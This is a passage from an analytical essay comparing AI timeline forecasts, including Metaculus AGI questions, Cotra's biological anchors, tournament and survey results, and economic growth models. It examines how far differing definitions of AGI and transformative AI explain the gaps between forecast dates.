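|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Many allowed, but the calculation assumes one | No | Profitable to use | No | Only if people used it wherever profitable |
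| Cotra, 2022 | Not specified | No | Not specified | No | No |
| Davidson, 2023 | Many allowed | No | Profitable to use | No, but businesses could within a year | No |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | One | No | No | No | No |
| Barnett, 2023 | Many allowed | Only if growth depends on them | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| AC | One, in many copies | No | 5% of a company's compute | No | No |
| SAR | One, in many copies | No | 1% for research, 5% for coding | No | No |
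| TED-AI | One, in many copies | No | Half of US AI compute for 10% of remote jobs | No | No |
| Strong AGI question | One | Yes, a model car | No | No | No |

Most of the later targets are closer to the strong AGI question than to an economic transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They are defined by what AI can do, whether or not growth follows. But a system could meet almost any of them without resolving the question. For example, a SAR could run an AI company's research without being able to handle physical objects, which the question requires.

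The two definitions also differ on cost. A system that needed a billion dollars of computing to answer the exam questions and build one car would still meet Metaculus's criteria. It wouldn't qualify as an AC, because a company can't replace its programmers with a system that needs more compute than the company owns.

The bigger difference is that the AI Futures milestones are harder to verify. Anyone can watch a robot assemble a Ferrari, but to establish that an AC exists, somebody would have to compare what a company's programmers would achieve without AI with what the AI would achieve without programmers. No company is likely to run that experiment. The milestones therefore share the main practical drawback of Cotra's original definition, which is that it depends on what would happen under conditions nobody has observed. METR's investigation shows how difficult the measurement is even with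 access to a company's internal data.

An economic milestone would be easier to observe, and the AI Futures Project considered one in December 2025. The leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world's output, by the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this calculation some weight but preferred to extrapolate capabilities, partly because it was unclear how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

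Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives SAR in 2027 a little under even odds and warns that people who discuss timelines often mean different things. He separates the development of a system with particular capabilities from its impact on the physical world. The word "transformative" blurs this distinction. In most runs of Kwa's model, AI research output is at least 300 times higher by 2035, which Kwa calls "clearly transformative AI". The model includes researchers, chips and algorithms, but no farms, factories or hospitals, so it can't show whether the economy would be growing at 30% a year or at 3%.

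## If a system passed the Metaculus tests, would the economy be transformed?

A system could pass every test and leave economic growth almost unchanged, or AI could transform the economy before any single system had passed. The gap between the two events depends on what AI costs to run, how much of the economy's work it can do and how quickly businesses adopt it, none of which the resolution criteria cover. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year (quoted in Cunningham's 2025 survey, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*), so AI would have to raise growth to roughly seven to ten times that rate to count as transformative.

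### Does either definition imply the other?

The strong question sets no limit on cost and requires only one finished car, but a business would want a system that is cheap and reliable. A system could cost $2 million a year to run, make an expensive mistake every week, and still resolve the question, but it would hardly change economic growth.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI give an idea of how cheap such a system would have to be in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. In one of their models, technology never improves. The economy just invests a share *s* of its output in machines and AI workers, each of which does the work of one person. Growth exceeds 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, if an AI worker costs no more than about

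*$150,000 × s^(10/7)*

The limit is $15,000 at a savings rate of 20%, which Western countries have often managed, and about $40,000 at a rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing for one AI worker would also cost about $15,000, assuming that AI software was as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, the cost rises to $150,000, and explosive growth becomes unlikely at the hardware prices of the time. So two systems could get identical results on the Metaculus tests but have very different effects on growth, because one cost ten times as much to run.

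Slow adoption is a separate problem from high costs and frequent errors, which can stop a system from being TAI at all. Under Cotra's definition, a system still counts as TAI if customers are reluctant to use it, and their reluctance only delays the growth.

Even a cheap, reliable system that passed the tests might be unable to do most remote jobs, as 80,000 Hours pointed out. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy set a much higher bar. His rough guess at the least capable AI that would cause explosive growth was a "virtual worker" able to do any task a top-quality remote worker can do.

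The economy could also be transformed without any system passing the Metaculus tests. Cotra and Barnett both allow for many specialised programs that transform the economy together, and none of these would need to hold a two-hour conversation or assemble a car.

Cotra's definition doesn't require the software to replace workers either. Tools that made people vastly more productive would also count if growth rose tenfold, though tools may not be able to raise it that much. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated an advanced economy like that of the United States from 2025 to 2045. Growth averaged 1.8% a year without AI and 2.0% with AI that only assisted people. However, Sytsma assumed that the number of people would still limit growth in the assistive case, and this assumption largely determined the result.

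Neither definition therefore implies the other. A system that passed the tests would make TAI more likely, since it would show that AI could do several very different things, but someone would still have to find out what it cost and what else it could do.

### How long would growth take to follow?

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance of at least 30% growth in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* covers the delay from AGI to the first year in which world output is 25% above every earlier year. The median forecast was 3.4 years, and it had barely changed by July 2026, when 69 people had forecast.

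The table gives these forecasts and three related ones, with quartiles in brackets where available.

| What forecasters predict | AI milestone | Median or probability | Forecasters | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until world output is 25% above every earlier year | AGI | 3.4 (−1.6 to 13.7) | 65 | October 2025 |
| Growth of at least 30% in one of the next 15 years | Human-level AI | 58% | 174 | October 2025 |
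| World growth five years later | AGI | 7.4% (3.4% to 11.6%) | 35 | October 2026 |
| First year in which world output is 30% above its earlier peak | None | 2055 (2035 to 2123) | 114 | October 2025 |
| World output doubles within four years, before 2050 | None | 43% | 92 | October 2025 |

The lower quartile is −1.6 years, so forecasters saw a one-in-four chance of the boom starting more than a year and a half before AGI. They evidently think something less than AGI could transform the economy.

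The questions don't all describe the milestone the same way. In the background to the question about the delay, nostramus describes AGI as the ability to understand or learn intellectual tasks at a human level, then offers Cotra's definition of TAI as a more concrete way to classify AI. The question about 30% growth refers to "human-level" AI. The 7.4% forecast comes from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series whose questions generally assume that AGI doesn't cause human extinction. Adding the 3.4-year delay to the strong question's median of April 2030 would put a boom in the autumn of 2033, but this calculation makes sense only if the people who forecast the delay had the strong question's tests in mind.

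The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. If the median delay is 3.4 years, a year of 25% growth is more likely than not within five years of AGI. Yet the forecast for growth five years after AGI has an upper quartile of 11.6%. The answers could fit if the 7.4% is an average over the five years and the boom is very short, since one year of 25% growth and four years of 3% average 7.1% a year. But the main arguments for explosive growth imply that it would reinforce itself rather than stop after a year.

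The more likely explanation is that a different small group of people answered each question. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) had a median of 9.4% and an upper quartile of 23.3%, from 32 forecasters. Sixteen months later it had 35 forecasters, and the upper quartile had halved. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so if all 35 are still active, the newest three account for 27% of the total weight. A few people joining or changing their minds could explain most of the fall.

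The 58% chance of 30% growth also looks low compared with the forecast delay. An upper quartile of 13.7 years implies at least a 75% chance of a year of 25% growth within 15 years of AGI. The higher growth threshold may explain some of the difference. When estimating the delay, forecasters may also have ignored futures in which growth never reaches 25%, which count as a "no" on the question about 30% growth.

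The largest conflict is with the calendar dates. In October 2025 the strong question's median was June 2033, more than 21 years before the median for the first 30% year. That gap exceeds even the upper quartile of the forecast delay, though the difference between two medians isn't the same as a median delay. Perhaps the forecasters who expected a short delay were imagining a more capable system than the strong question's tests require.

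Costs alone could plausibly delay the transformation by several years. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years. At that rate, a system that was ten times too expensive when it passed the tests would take about eight years to become affordable, or less if its software also became more efficient.

Growth of 7.4% would be about two and a half times the current rate. That is well short of Cotra's threshold, but life could still change considerably. Forecasters in the same Metaculus series expected only 39.7% of the US population covered by employment statistics to have jobs five years after AGI, though just 28 people answered.

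### Why some economists expect explosive growth

If AI could do everything workers do, companies could copy AI workers and pay for more copies out of what the existing ones earn. Davidson argues that this would restore a feedback loop that sped up economic growth until about 1880. Better ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Then families in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily, by about 2% a year.

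The loop has to overcome the fact that new ideas keep getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

*Y = A × K^β*

where *A* is productivity and *K* is the combined stock of machines and AI workers. American data suggest that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. If *β* is 1, doubling *K* doubles production directly, and the additional research raises it by another 25%, so output ends up 2.5 times as high. The economy can then afford the next doubling of *K* sooner than the last, and growth keeps accelerating.

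In this model, growth accelerates if *β* + 0.32 > 1, which means that doubling the machines and AI workers, with no new ideas, would raise output by more than 60%. Shortages of land, energy or materials would therefore have to be quite serious to stop the acceleration. But the model assumes that AI can do all the work, including the research.

### What could hold growth down

In Asterisk's 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy explained to Besiroglu why automating most of the work might not be enough to transform the economy. Suppose inventing new technology involves a huge number of tasks, all of them essential, and each takes 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who used to do them can help with the rest. Their help exactly offsets the extra work, and the economy keeps growing at 2%.

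Even if machines could suddenly do half the tasks involved in invention instantly, people would still have to do the other half. With twice as many people on each remaining task, invention would take half as long. For growth to explode, AI would have to take over tasks much faster than machines have in the past, or take over all of them. Clancy thinks this model fits the twentieth century well. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers changed how people lived and worked, but growth per person in the United States stayed at around 2%.

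Besiroglu replied that earlier inventions each automated a small part of production and required businesses to reorganise, while AI that could do everything people do might take over many tasks at once. Companies can also buy more chips much faster than a country can raise more workers. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance once AI could do most human tasks, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. Explosive growth here meant at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, a stricter standard than one exceptional year.

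How much AI could achieve while people still did some of the work depends on how well the economy copes with bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu use a simple model in which people must still do a fraction *f* of all tasks and AI does as much as anyone wants of the rest. Output eventually rises by a factor of

*f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)*

The parameter *ρ* is negative, and the lower it is, the less an abundance of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. If people still do 10% of tasks and *ρ* is −1, output rises a hundredfold. Estimates of how easily American businesses can replace labour with machines imply values of *ρ* between −1.2 and −0.14, so −1 is fairly cautious.

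A hundredfold increase means growth of 36% a year if it takes 15 years, 10% if it takes 50, and less than 5% if it takes a century. Clancy could therefore accept that AI would eventually make the world a hundred times richer and still doubt that growth would ever be explosive. The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will take over the tasks it can do.

The hundredfold figure also assumes an unlimited supply of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Running more would require many more chips and new power stations to supply them. Manual work also needs robots, and an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. Davidson lists other delays that cheap AI might not remove, including mining and transporting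 materials and running physical experiments. He gave a 25% chance that an obstacle of this kind would prevent 30% growth, but said he had done very little research on the question.

Governments could also slow growth by restricting large training runs or requiring people to do certain jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that allowed AI to spread would gain a great deal. They compare such regulation to England's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself by restricting the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers got both the machinery and the workers out of the country.

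This example shows how hard it is to keep a technology away from foreigners who want it. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can resist using a technology at home. If Clancy is right about bottlenecks, a government that required a person to approve every medicine, building and court ruling might slow everything that depended on them, without having to ban AI from most of the economy.

### How big are the estimates?

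Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He estimated a 45% chance that a virtual worker would arrive by 2080, and a 60% chance of explosive growth if AI that capable arrived. Multiplying these gives 27%, and he added a little for explosive growth from other causes. He used 2080 because, in some of his models, growth might take a few decades to reach 30% a year, even with AI that could do everything people can. He thought allowing decades was conservative and expected the delay to be years.

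Davidson's 60% is the relevant number for someone asking what would happen after AI arrives, but later papers have confused this kind of conditional estimate with overall probabilities. Erdil and Besiroglu describe his 30%, an overall probability, as the chance of explosive growth given sufficiently advanced AI. They gave about even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth would happen this century, but *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the chance of explosive growth if the AI is developed. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu gave AI that matches people an 80% chance of arriving this century. If so, even odds of both events imply about a 63% chance of explosive growth once the AI exists, close to Davidson's 60% and Besiroglu's own 65%.

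Other researchers estimate growth rates instead of probabilities:

| Estimate | What the AI does | Annual growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | All work, within 20 years | About 18% | Cunningham |
| GATE, default settings | A growing share of all tasks | 30% worldwide by 2035 | Cunningham |
| RAND, assistive AI | Helps workers and researchers | 2.0% on average, 2025–2045 | Sytsma |
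| RAND, autonomous AI | Replaces workers and researchers | 5.8% on average, 2025–2045 | Sytsma |
| Economists' median | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% in the US, 2045–2049 | Karger and colleagues |
| AI experts' median | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 5.3% in the US, 2045–2049 | Karger and colleagues |

In Korinek and Suh's baseline, full automation leads to 18% annual growth, which would double output in just over four years and so falls slightly short of Cotra's threshold. Wages in that scenario fall by about 85%, because labour is no longer scarce once machines can do the same work.

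GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, gives the highest growth partly because it assumes that a planner invests whatever is best for society in the long run. That came to about $25 trillion for AI in 2025, far more than anyone actually spent. Its results for partial automation also vary widely. Cunningham quotes growth above 20% when AI does 30% of tasks, and growth of 12% when it does 40%. Erdil, the lead author, said he didn't personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. GATE is more useful for studying how investment and automation reinforce each other than for predicting a date.

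Sytsma's autonomous scenario also makes optimistic assumptions about AI: each agent does the work of one to ten people, businesses adopt agents without disruption, and safety is not a concern. Yet across 1,000 simulations the median growth rate was only 4.6%, and a few extremely fast runs pulled the average up to 5.8%. The two most important inputs were the number of agents a given amount of computing hardware could support and the share of output invested in that hardware. Growth increased sharply only when agents made up at least 90% of researchers. So AI that could replace any worker might still not transform the economy within 20 years if it was expensive to run. A system could pass the Metaculus tests without being TAI for the same reason.

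People often compare these estimates with much lower ones that concern a different kind of AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Cunningham explains that Acemoglu assumed AI could affect 20% of tasks and that businesses would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Korinek and Suh, who were considering AGI, assumed 100%. Both estimates could be right for the kind of AI they concern.

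Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking everyone about the same AI. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can outperform any freelance programmer, shorten years of research to months or days, and control robots that can help in any home or factory. These abilities count only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people, so the scenario is in most ways more demanding than the strong question. The researchers also told participants that regulation and social norms might delay adoption.

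The median economist still expected American growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, below the 4.1% average from 1951 to 1973. AI experts expected 5.3%, and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, expected 4.0%. The groups were fairly small, with 64 economists, 47 AI experts and 35 superforecasters. The economists' most common reason was that businesses take a long time to adopt new technology, as they did with electricity, cars and personal computers. Others mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

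The typical economist in the survey gave a 10% chance that growth would average more than 7% a year in the late 2040s, even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance of 30% growth in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. These forecasts differ partly because the economists were predicting a five-year average for one country, while the Metaculus forecasters were predicting the best single year for the world. But the economists' scenario already assumed very capable AI, so a weaker definition of AI can't explain their lower forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy more because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it than because they had different views of how fast AI would improve.

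## What happens when the same people forecast different definitions?

The same people often give very different answers when the definition changes. In one tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to pass a demanding list of tests by 2060, but in a survey soon afterwards they gave only a 3.8% chance of explosive economic growth by 2070. Metaculus and Cotra differ in both who is forecasting and what event they forecast, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from each. A better comparison keeps the same forecasters and changes only the definition. The tournament, several surveys of AI researchers and Metaculus' own pair of questions all come close to this.

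### Three definitions in one tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for four months in 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, though far fewer answered each question.

One question asked when "advanced AI" would exist. Its tests were close to those of the strong AGI question, but with the weak question's Atari game in place of the model car. After the tournament, the institute sent participants a survey that defined two other events and asked how likely each was by 2070:

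- AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly as such systems would.
- TAI meant a year in which world output was more than 15% above that of any earlier year.

The table gives the median answers, with the number of people who answered in brackets. The AI experts are also included among all experts.

| Group | Date of advanced AI | 90% interval | AGI by 2070 | TAI by 2070 |
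|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (32–34) | 2035–2120 | 13% (78) | 3.8% (78) |
| All experts | 2046 (23–24) | 2029–2097 | 25% (59) | 16% (58) |
| AI experts | 2046 (9) | 2029–2100 | 20% (23) | 15% (23) |

The superforecasters' interval for advanced AI implies roughly a 60% chance by 2070, compared with 13% for AGI, which has to be able to replace human labour, and 3.8% for TAI, which requires an economic boom. The survey didn't collect median dates, so these answers don't show how many years apart the superforecasters expected the three events to be, but they suggest that both AGI and TAI were expected well over a decade after advanced AI.

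The survey's definition of TAI also differs from Cotra's. It requires less growth, but the growth has to actually happen. When Hadshar put some of the superforecasters' other forecasts into Cotra's model, the model gave about a 35% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2070.

Dividing each group's TAI figure by its AGI figure shows roughly how likely the group thought a boom would be once AI could replace human labour. The result is 29% for superforecasters and 64% for experts. The experts' figure is close to Davidson's 60%, although he asked about growth twice as fast. The calculation is crude because it divides one median by another, and AGI that arrived in 2065 might not have affected growth by 2070.

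### Did only the definition change?

The tournament and the survey differed in other ways too. Tournament forecasters worked in teams, could win prizes for well-argued reasons, and had an incentive to be accurate on long-range questions. The survey had no incentives and no discussion. It also ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The release was more likely to make people expect AI sooner, so it is unlikely to explain the survey's lower probabilities.

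The two groups overlap only partly, since 78 superforecasters answered the survey and at most 34 had given a date for advanced AI. But the median tournament forecasts of people who did both were the same as everyone else's, 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

Both the tournament and the survey asked whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Superforecasters gave this a 2.75% chance in the tournament and 3% in the survey, so the loss of incentives and teammates seems to have made little difference to them. The experts' median fell from 16.9% in the tournament to 10% in the survey, and the AI experts' median fell from 25% to 5%. But only ten experts, five of them AI experts, answered the question in the tournament, compared with 58 experts, including 23 AI experts, in the survey, so the drop doesn't show that anyone changed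 their mind.

The form of the question is a more serious problem. Forecasters gave a date for advanced AI in the tournament, but a probability of AGI and TAI by a fixed year in the survey. Surveys of AI researchers have repeatedly found that people expect AI later when asked for a probability by a fixed year than when asked for a date. Some of the fall from 60% to 13% may therefore be due to the form of the question rather than the definition.

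Another tournament question avoids this problem because it also used fixed years. It asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, which suggests a little over 40% by 2070. That is still about three times the 13% they gave for AI that could fully replace human labour. But the cleanest comparison is between AGI and TAI, because the same people forecast both in the same survey for the same year.

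Even when the same people forecast both definitions, their answers were inconsistent. The survey defined TAI as a year of growth above 15%, so TAI by 2070 can't be more likely than a year of such growth by 2100. Yet all three groups gave the earlier deadline a higher median probability: 3.8% against 3% for superforecasters, 16% against 10% for experts, and 15% against 5% for AI experts. The medians could only come out in this order if some people in each group gave the earlier deadline a higher probability.

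For superforecasters, the inconsistency is less than one percentage point and the difference between their AGI and TAI forecasts is about nine, so they probably saw TAI as much less likely than AGI. For AI experts, the inconsistency is ten points and the difference is only five, so their answers are too noisy to show whether the definition mattered.

Hadshar found a further inconsistency in the answers about AGI. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps. Respondents seem to have been more willing to agree that AGI would arise than to give it a probability of at least 50%.

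In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about two more events. One was AGI, which *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines as a commercial system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as a person. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

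The same panel also forecast when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028, about 20 years earlier than the panel's dates for AGI, which would have to do nearly all desk work. The gap is somewhat larger than that because the AGI dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' median for AGI is in the late 2050s.

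### Every task or every occupation

The largest gap is between forecasts for two definitions that should mean almost the same thing. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, explains that some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimate when machines will be able to do this for every *occupation*.

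| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In every survey, the researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation about 70 years or more after they could do every task. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the occupations should come first. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first results, in which the forecast for occupations was 122 years away.

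In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and a different 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI. Skipped questions don't explain the difference either. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, they asked people about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

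In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues suggested two more explanations. The first is that "occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does. But when respondents were asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science, with 77. The second is that people read the question as asking when employers would actually replace their workers, although it told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

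Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap in respondents' raw answers to the 2023 survey, so it doesn't come from the way AI Impacts combined them. Half of the respondents gave a number of years for a fixed probability, and their median for a 50% chance was 20 years for all tasks and 70 for all occupations. The other half gave a probability for a fixed number of years, and their median chance within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

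The choice between these two forms had a large effect even though the definition stayed the same. For every task, people put a 50% chance 17 years away when they chose the years and 34 years away when they chose the probabilities.

Adamczewski also found that, when asked about the full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100, one large group thought it almost certain and another thought it almost impossible. The 2116 date falls between these groups, so it doesn't represent a typical view. Answers about tasks were not split this way. People may have interpreted the question about occupations in two different ways, though they may also have disagreed about the future.

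Adamczewski pooled the two sets of answers, averaged them differently, and got a single median of 2073. News reports and other writers have quoted the date for tasks, 2047, far more often than the later date for occupations, even though the two questions are nearly the same.

A smaller survey varied only the threshold. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate various shares of the tasks that people do for pay. The median respondent thought 21.5% was already possible and gave even odds of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. The harder target comes later, as it should, and these forecasts imply that going from 90% to 99% would take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%.

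AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still used the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The 2023 answers predate most of the progress that has moved other forecasts, so the gap between 2047 and 2116 is more useful than the dates themselves.

### Why the two Metaculus dates moved closer

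Metaculus has asked both of its AGI questions since 2020, and the gap between their median forecasts has shrunk from about 12 years to about three. The 2022 figures come from Hadshar, the October 2025 figures from the weak question's page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the rest from Metaculus lists of open questions.

| Reading | Weak question | Strong question | Gap |
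|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.6 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 years |
| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

The gap could have shrunk even if nobody had changed their mind about how much harder the strong tests are. Suppose they require *D* more factors of ten in effective compute than the weak tests, and effective compute grows by *r* factors of ten a year. Then

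*gap in years = D / r*

If *D* is three orders of magnitude, the gap is six years when effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and three years when it grows by a full one. The gap would be 7.5 years at the rate in Cotra's 2020 report, a factor of ten every 2.5 years, and 2.7 years at Kwa's starting rate of 13-fold a year. Nobody has measured *D*, so three is only an illustration, but doubling the number of orders of magnitude gained each year halves the gap whatever *D* is.

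The formula also fits the spread of forecasts in autumn 2026. The lower quartiles of the two questions were a year and a half apart, the medians about three years and the upper quartiles about seven. The formula predicts this widening gap if the later dates come from people who expect slower progress.

Faster progress could explain the whole change since 2022 only if forecasters now expect AI to advance almost four times as fast as they expected then. Since October 2025 the gap has shrunk by a factor of 1.8, and the doubling of Anthropic's pace that Lifland and colleagues took from METR would be enough to explain that. METR published its estimate after the autumn reading, but forecasters may already have noticed the faster pace. However, the estimate is about software, and more effective compute may not help much with building the model car.

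The gap may also have shrunk because forecasters now think the car is less of an obstacle, which would reduce *D*. Another possible explanation involves the weak question's date, which was 2028 in 2022 and has stayed within about a year of that since, while the strong question's date has moved a decade earlier. The weak date may now depend mostly on when somebody runs the tests. If so, better AI can't bring it much closer, and the gap shrinks because only the strong date can move.

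The people making the forecasts have also changed. The strong question's median was January 2032 in December 2024 and April 2030 in February 2025, according to copies of its Metaculus page. By October 2025 it had slipped by more than three years to June 2033, and by early December 2026 it was back at April 2030. AI didn't get worse during 2025, but about 300 people joined the question between February and October. Since the newest hundred or so forecasts largely determine the median, the newcomers could have moved it without anyone else revising a forecast.

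### Do forecasters read the criteria?

A different definition can explain a different date only if forecasters had the definition in mind, and at least some in the tournament did. One team pointed out that nobody was likely to build a system with exactly the four required abilities, so the question might have to wait for a much better system that had them as a by-product. The developers of that system might not bother to show that it could play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another team noted that the question might never resolve if researchers chose a different game. In 2022, these forecasters correctly anticipated why the weak AGI question would still be open in 2026.

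A third team compared its question with the strong AGI question and concluded that its own was easier. But the superforecasters' median date for passing the easier tests was 2060, when the Metaculus forecast for the harder ones was 2040. Easier tests should be passed sooner, so the 20-year gap must come from a disagreement about AI or about how hard the tests are to pass.

Tournament forecasters had to explain their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for good explanations, so they had an incentive to read the questions carefully. Survey respondents spend much less time on each question. AI Impacts uses definitions only a few sentences long and tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, but Grace and colleagues still suspect that some people took feasibility to mean adoption. Specialists can make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and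 Scenario Analysis* describes the full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", which respondents to that question were told to ignore.

The Metaculus criteria are longer, and users can submit a date without opening them. Some commenters on the AGI questions doubt that most forecasters have read the criteria, while another expected regular users to be used to looking for differences between a question's wording and its intent. The order of the two medians doesn't show which view is right, because someone who had read only the titles would also expect a "general" system to arrive after a "weakly general" one.

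Metaculus' question about superintelligence provides a better check. In autumn 2026, its 357 forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak question's median gives January 2030, ten months before the strong question's median. In October 2025, when the expected wait was 33 months, the same calculation gave July 2030, almost three years before the strong question's median at the time.

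The more likely explanation for this order is that the people forecasting superintelligence weren't thinking about the strong question's tests, or that many of those forecasting the strong question had a less dramatic future in mind. Someone who takes the criteria literally could still defend the order, since a superintelligent AI might exist before anyone has given it a robot and car parts to assemble. But a credible statement from its developers would also settle the strong question, and they should be able to make one soon after building it. Because the two groups may have pictured different futures, the three years between the weak and strong medians may not match the interval that any individual forecaster expects.

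## How many years of the gap can definitions account for?

Definitions probably account for one to four of the 12 or 13 years that separated biological anchors from the strong AGI question in 2022. In late 2026 the compute-based forecast gave a date a little under three years earlier than the strong AGI question did, and definitions probably account for one or two of those years. Both ranges are rough, because nobody has asked the same people to forecast all of these events by the same method on the same day.

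A gap between two published dates can come from four things:

- definition, if the forecasts are for different events;
- inputs, if the forecasters put different numbers into similar calculations;
- method, if one date comes straight out of a model and the other from somebody's overall judgment;
- date of forecast, if one forecast is older and takes less of the recent news into account.

These can have opposite effects on the gap, so the effect of one can be larger than the whole gap. In autumn 2026, the weak AGI question's median and the AI Futures Project's date for SAR both fell in 2027. Running an AI company's research is much harder than passing the weak question's four tests, so the definitions alone should have made the SAR date later. Some other difference must have offset this. The Metaculus forecasters may have expected slower progress, or a long wait for somebody to run the tests.

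### Two mistakes in dividing up the years

The easiest way to estimate a delay is to subtract one median from another, and the answer can be badly wrong. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| Future | AI passes the tests | Economic boom begins | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
| B | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| C | 2060 | 2061 | 1 year |
| Median | 2040 | 2050 | 1 year |

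Subtracting the medians gives a delay of ten years, but in two of the three futures the boom follows within a year.

This may explain why Metaculus forecasters in October 2025 expected a delay of 3.4 years, although their median dates for AGI and for 30% growth were more than 21 years apart. They put a quarter of the probability for the growth date after 2123. Futures in which the boom takes a century make the median date much later, even if most booms would come quickly.

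There is also no single correct share of the gap to attribute to definitions. Suppose a crowd thinks passing its tests will take six more factors of ten in effective compute and expects one factor of ten a year, so it expects to wait six years. A modeller thinks transforming the economy will take nine more factors of ten and expects only half a factor a year, so she expects to wait 18 years, which makes the gap 12 years.

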